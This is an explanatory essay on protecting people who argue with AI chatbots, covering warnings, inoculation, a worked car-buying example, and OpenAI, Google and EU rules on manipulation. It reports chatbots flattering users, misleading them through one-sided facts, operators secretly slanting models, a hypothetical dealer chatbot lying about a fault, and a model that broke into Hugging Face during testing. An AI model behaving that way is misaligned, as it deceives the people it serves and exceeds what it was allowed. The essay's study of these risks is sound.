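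The proof covers only questions that debaters can break down in this stable way. A debater defending an important truth that depends on one fragile piece of evidence would lose. Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do fundamentally better if it treats the judge's decisions as a black box, as all the earlier theoretical work does. Their guarantee treats the judge's decisions on the small points that end each debate as the standard of truth. If jargon and padding can sway a judge on those points, as they may have done in the detective stories, a dishonest debater could still win.

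## What protects a person who argues with an AI?

People who argue with a chatbot usually have to rely on their own habits, the developer's safeguards and the law, because few have a second AI opposing it under formal debate rules. Researchers have tested only a few protections on people talking to an AI. Others have indirect support, for example from experiments on models alone, and some are just sensible advice.

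| Who acts | Tested on people talking to an AI | Supported indirectly | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | None | Checking claims elsewhere; starting a fresh chat without stating a view; asking a second model for criticism | Deciding beforehand what would change one's mind; stopping when angry or tired |
| Developer, operator or teacher | Warnings, accuracy instructions and shorter, slower replies (all helped); labels saying that the speaker is an AI (little or no help) | Training against sycophancy; refusing to argue for falsehoods; inoculation | Software that flags manipulation during a chat |

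### Warnings, labels and inoculation

A short warning can make a political conversation with an AI much less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some first read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade by emphasising one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The AI argued against their view, or for a randomly chosen side if they were near the middle.

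Across the two experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That was a difference of only about two points on a 100-point scale, because these conversations were less persuasive than many in earlier studies. The second experiment's result was borderline on its own. Some participants in that experiment were also told which side the AI would argue for, but this gave them no detectable extra protection. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

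Participants read the warning just before talking to an AI that was trying to persuade them. People might soon stop reading a permanent notice under every chat. Orchinik and Rand also note that both sides of these political questions have reasonable arguments, so the results may differ for factual beliefs.

The experiments also did not test whether a warning makes people resist good arguments as much as bad ones. If it does, it could do harm. In the earlier example of a hundred disputes, the AI is right in 70 and people yield 40% of the time. If a warning halves that rate whether or not the AI is right, 14 people correct a mistake instead of 28, and 6 give up a right answer instead of 12. The number who end up right falls from 46 to 38. But if the AI is right in only 30 of the disputes, the same warning raises that number from 54 to 62. Warnings therefore make most sense for chatbots that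 someone has instructed to persuade.

Labels that only identify the speaker as an AI seem to protect people much less than warnings do. They did not weaken the effect of flattery in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, or the effect of arguments about immigration in experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues. Perhaps a warning works better because it gives people a reason to doubt what they read, though these studies did not compare the two directly.

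People can also practise resisting persuasion. In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that hearing a weakened argument prepares people to resist a stronger one later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies this idea to teaching people about AI, and argues that students need to experience an AI's failures as well as hear about them. It cites Banas and Rains, who reviewed many experiments in 2010 and found that inoculation worked in a range of settings and protected people against arguments the training had not covered.

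In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude less often after catching it arguing for a wrong answer, which is consistent with inoculation. But a review from 2010 can't show that inoculation works against a language model that answers every objection with a new argument. The four-week study of misinformation also found no lasting gain in people's own judgement.

Another proposed protection, the subject of *AI Watchdog* (2026), is an interface in which AI agents detect manipulative patterns in chats and help the user defend against them. False urgency would probably be easier for such a tool to detect than a one-sided list of true facts. The tool might also flag the wrong conversations, since manipulative cues predicted persuasion poorly in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

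### One dispute from start to finish

Walsh reports that the researchers who studied the consultants recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic answers instead of confident narratives, but reports no test of this advice. The car buyer's dispute shows how these and other precautions might work together. The seller wants €14,500, the chatbot has said €12,500, and the buyer thinks the chatbot is wrong.

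Before arguing any further, the buyer writes down what would settle the question. If at least seven of ten similar cars are listed for less than €13,500, the buyer will accept that this one is overpriced. Without a standard like this, the buyer could easily dismiss each unwelcome price as an exception, or give in after reading thirty fluent claims.

Next, the buyer opens a temporary chat, which doesn't draw on memories of the earlier argument, and describes the car without mentioning the asking price or either opinion. Tests on models support both steps. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model was less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible to it, and Huang and Zhang found that a user's opposing opinion could make models abandon their own. If the new estimate is close to the old one, the argument probably didn't produce the first. That estimate could still be wrong, because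 the same model may make the same mistake twice.

The buyer asks for a short answer with a price range, the three most important reasons and anything that would change the estimate. Three reasons are easier to check than a long list, and the AI that competed against debaters lost its lead when it had to reply briefly and slowly. However, Lee's small models corrected fewer of their mistakes when they had little room to reconsider, so it is better to let the model reason at length and ask only for a short final answer.

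Suppose the chatbot's estimate is now €12,300 to €13,000, plus up to €800 if the seller has an invoice for the new engine. The buyer leaves the chat and looks up ten similar cars. Six cost less than €13,500, three cost slightly more and one costs €14,600. These prices fall just short of the buyer's standard, but they hardly support paying €14,500. This check is the most useful step because the chatbot has no influence over the listings. It would be much less useful if the chatbot had chosen them.

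The buyer then shows the estimate to another company's model and asks for the strongest objection, without saying who made the estimate. The consultant study recommends a version of this for companies, in which "judge agents" criticise the output of other AI systems. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, people judged claims better after hearing two AIs argue than after hearing one, which gives some support to using a second AI.

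A second model may miss an error because it makes the same mistakes as the first, so its approval is weaker evidence than it seems. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. If the second model shares half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong at least 5% of the time. A model asked for objections will also usually find some, so the person needs to check those objections too.

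In this case, the second model's answer includes the objection that nobody has inspected the gearbox. The buyer pays a mechanic €150 and learns that the gearbox is failing, which neither chatbot could have detected.

By now the buyer is tired and annoyed, and puts off the decision until the morning. There is little evidence that this helps. In the conversations that Moore and colleagues tracked, people's views moved most in the first few messages, so stopping late may not undo much. More than half of the effect in the political experiments faded within a month, but nobody has measured how much fades overnight. Waiting mainly keeps the buyer from signing anything while tired and annoyed.

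All this takes an evening and €150. That is reasonable for a car, but nobody would do it to choose a film.

Some disputes can't be settled by looking up a fact. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend could describe it as a dispute between two people, without saying which of them is asking. A model that tends to side with the user would then have no indication of which side is the user's. This advice is untested, and the chatbot's answer would still rest on one person's account. The best outside check is probably to ask someone who knows both people, or to listen to the friend.

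### Refusing to be argued out of a view

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander thinks that most people are right not to accept the unwelcome conclusion of a valid argument on a subject they can't check, though this may look like stubbornness. A friend in business had complained that job applicants wouldn't accept such conclusions, and said they lacked the basic skill of believing arguments.

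His example is his own reading about ancient history. He found Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric theories convincing, then the critics, then Velikovsky's defenders. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe writers, who were equally convincing and contradicted one another. If a false argument would seem just as good to him as a true one, he reasons, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, and he should keep the view he started with.

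Chatbots make it easy to repeat this experience. A person who has just been convinced can open a new chat and ask for the best case for the opposite conclusion. If that case is equally convincing, the person has learned not to rely on feeling convinced. No trial has tested this as a protection, and the two cases might leave people confused.

The policy also blocks good arguments, which is a serious drawback. Many people who gave up a conspiracy theory after talking to GPT-4 Turbo would have kept believing it if they had followed Alexander's advice. Another objection is that false views have convincing arguments mainly in distant, abstract subjects such as ancient history. Most everyday questions are easier to test.

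How much a person loses by ignoring answers they can't check also depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose again that the AI is right in 70 of 100 disputes, and that the person can check half of them and gets those 50 right. The AI is right in 35 of the other 50. The person would get 65 right in all by ignoring the AI in those disputes, and 85 by accepting its answers. But if an operator had slanted the AI on the subjects the person can't check, so that it was right in only 10 of those 50, the person would get 90 right by ignoring it and only 60 by accepting its answers.

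The person should therefore consider how reliable the AI is on that kind of question and who gave it its instructions. This fits Alexander's reasoning better than it may seem. Someone can accept an answer because the source is usually right, even if they can't judge the argument for it.

### What safer chatbots would cost honest users

Telling a model to be accurate seems to have the fewest drawbacks of the measures open to developers. The instruction made GPT-4o less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but no less effective at arguing against them. People with a correct but unusual view may find it harder to get a fair hearing if the model treats that view as an error. The instruction also does little about arguments that mislead by using only selected facts.

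A limit on message length would affect many more people. Someone who wants to understand a diagnosis or a contract needs more than the 54 words that the debaters typically wrote. A short first reply with the option to ask for more would inconvenience these readers less, but it would also be a weaker protection, because a person in the middle of an argument is likely to ask for more.

Training a model not to give in could make it stubborn, as happened when Lee altered a small model to keep its answers. This would hurt users whose objections are sound. Developers can check for this by measuring how often the model changes its answer when the user is right and when the user is wrong. Training a model this way may also lose them customers, since people in the study by Cheng and colleagues preferred the AI that agreed with them.

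A rule that models must refuse to argue for falsehoods would hinder novelists, students preparing for a debate, and historians who want to understand a discredited belief. The developer would also have to decide what is false, which is easy for the moon landings and much harder for the origin of COVID-19. A narrower rule could let users request a one-sided case but stop operators from secretly instructing the model to mislead users. The text might be identical in both cases, but a user who requested it knows it is one-sided.

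El-Sayed and colleagues suggest further measures, including prompts that steer models away from manipulation, classifiers that detect it, and research into models' internal workings. They argue for precaution because there are too many conversations for people to review, and because an AI can persuade in steps too small for anyone to notice.

### What OpenAI and Google have promised

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks only capabilities that could kill or badly injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and the harm must be either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria. It said it would address the risk through its rules for how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning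 or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Under this definition, many small losses could add up to severe damage. If 100 million people each overpaid by €2,000 for a car, together they would lose €200 billion. But the losses would build up gradually and could be remedied, so they would probably still fall outside the framework. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

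Manipulation returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company intends to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

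OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. Monitoring may well catch a propaganda campaign run from many accounts, but is less likely to catch a chatbot persuading one person of something false. Researchers already have tests that could be run before release, such as FAR.AI's test of whether models will argue for harmful claims.

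When OpenAI (2026) published this document, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting that framework too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives reasons unrelated to persuasion: one new model had come close to OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability, and another had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

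Google's written policy goes further, as the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google would then have to make a documented case that its safeguards were adequate before releasing the model to the public. Google DeepMind (2026) links the threshold to the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

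Google also describes this threshold as exploratory. It covers only misuse, in which someone uses a model to cause harm, so it would exclude a chatbot that flatters its users because of how Google trained it. Google recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. But individuals' defences are mostly untested.

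An ordinary argument is more likely to fall under a company's rules for everyday behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026, organised around five values that include faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. A dispute in which the user may or may not be right is a hard case. The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and they do not always behave that way.

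### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a draft of the ban from 2023, and the final Act, whose ban has applied since February 2025, has much the same substance. It forbids companies to sell or use an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
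- Someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

This ban probably doesn't cover most of the harms that can come from arguing with a chatbot. A chatbot that gets the price of a car wrong by mistake isn't using a manipulative technique, and one that agrees too readily as a side effect of its training probably isn't either. If an argument changes someone's opinion on immigration but not what they do, there is no decision for the ban to cover.

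A dealer's chatbot that lies about a failing gearbox comes much closer. It deceives the buyer on purpose, and the buyer buys a car they would otherwise have refused. It is less clear whether a loss of €2,000 is "significant harm". The chatbot that gave thirty true statements and left out the gearbox fault is a harder case, because someone would have to show that the selection was deceptive.

The Act also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This is useful to know, but the experiments with labels suggest that knowing it won't make people much harder to persuade.

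Companies that make general-purpose AI models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess. This risk concerns attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it could cover an AI that misleads a politician about an adviser, but probably not one that misleads a car buyer.

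*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* argues that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers. This is plausible for a chatbot that campaigns on a political issue. It is less so for a sales conversation, where the buyer expects some persuasion and sees the arguments but not the instructions the AI was given.

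The buyer in this example would probably get more help from the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices. It forbids traders to mislead consumers by making false statements or leaving out important information, whether they use a salesman or a chatbot. The buyer would still have to discover the faulty gearbox and prove that the dealer had misled them.
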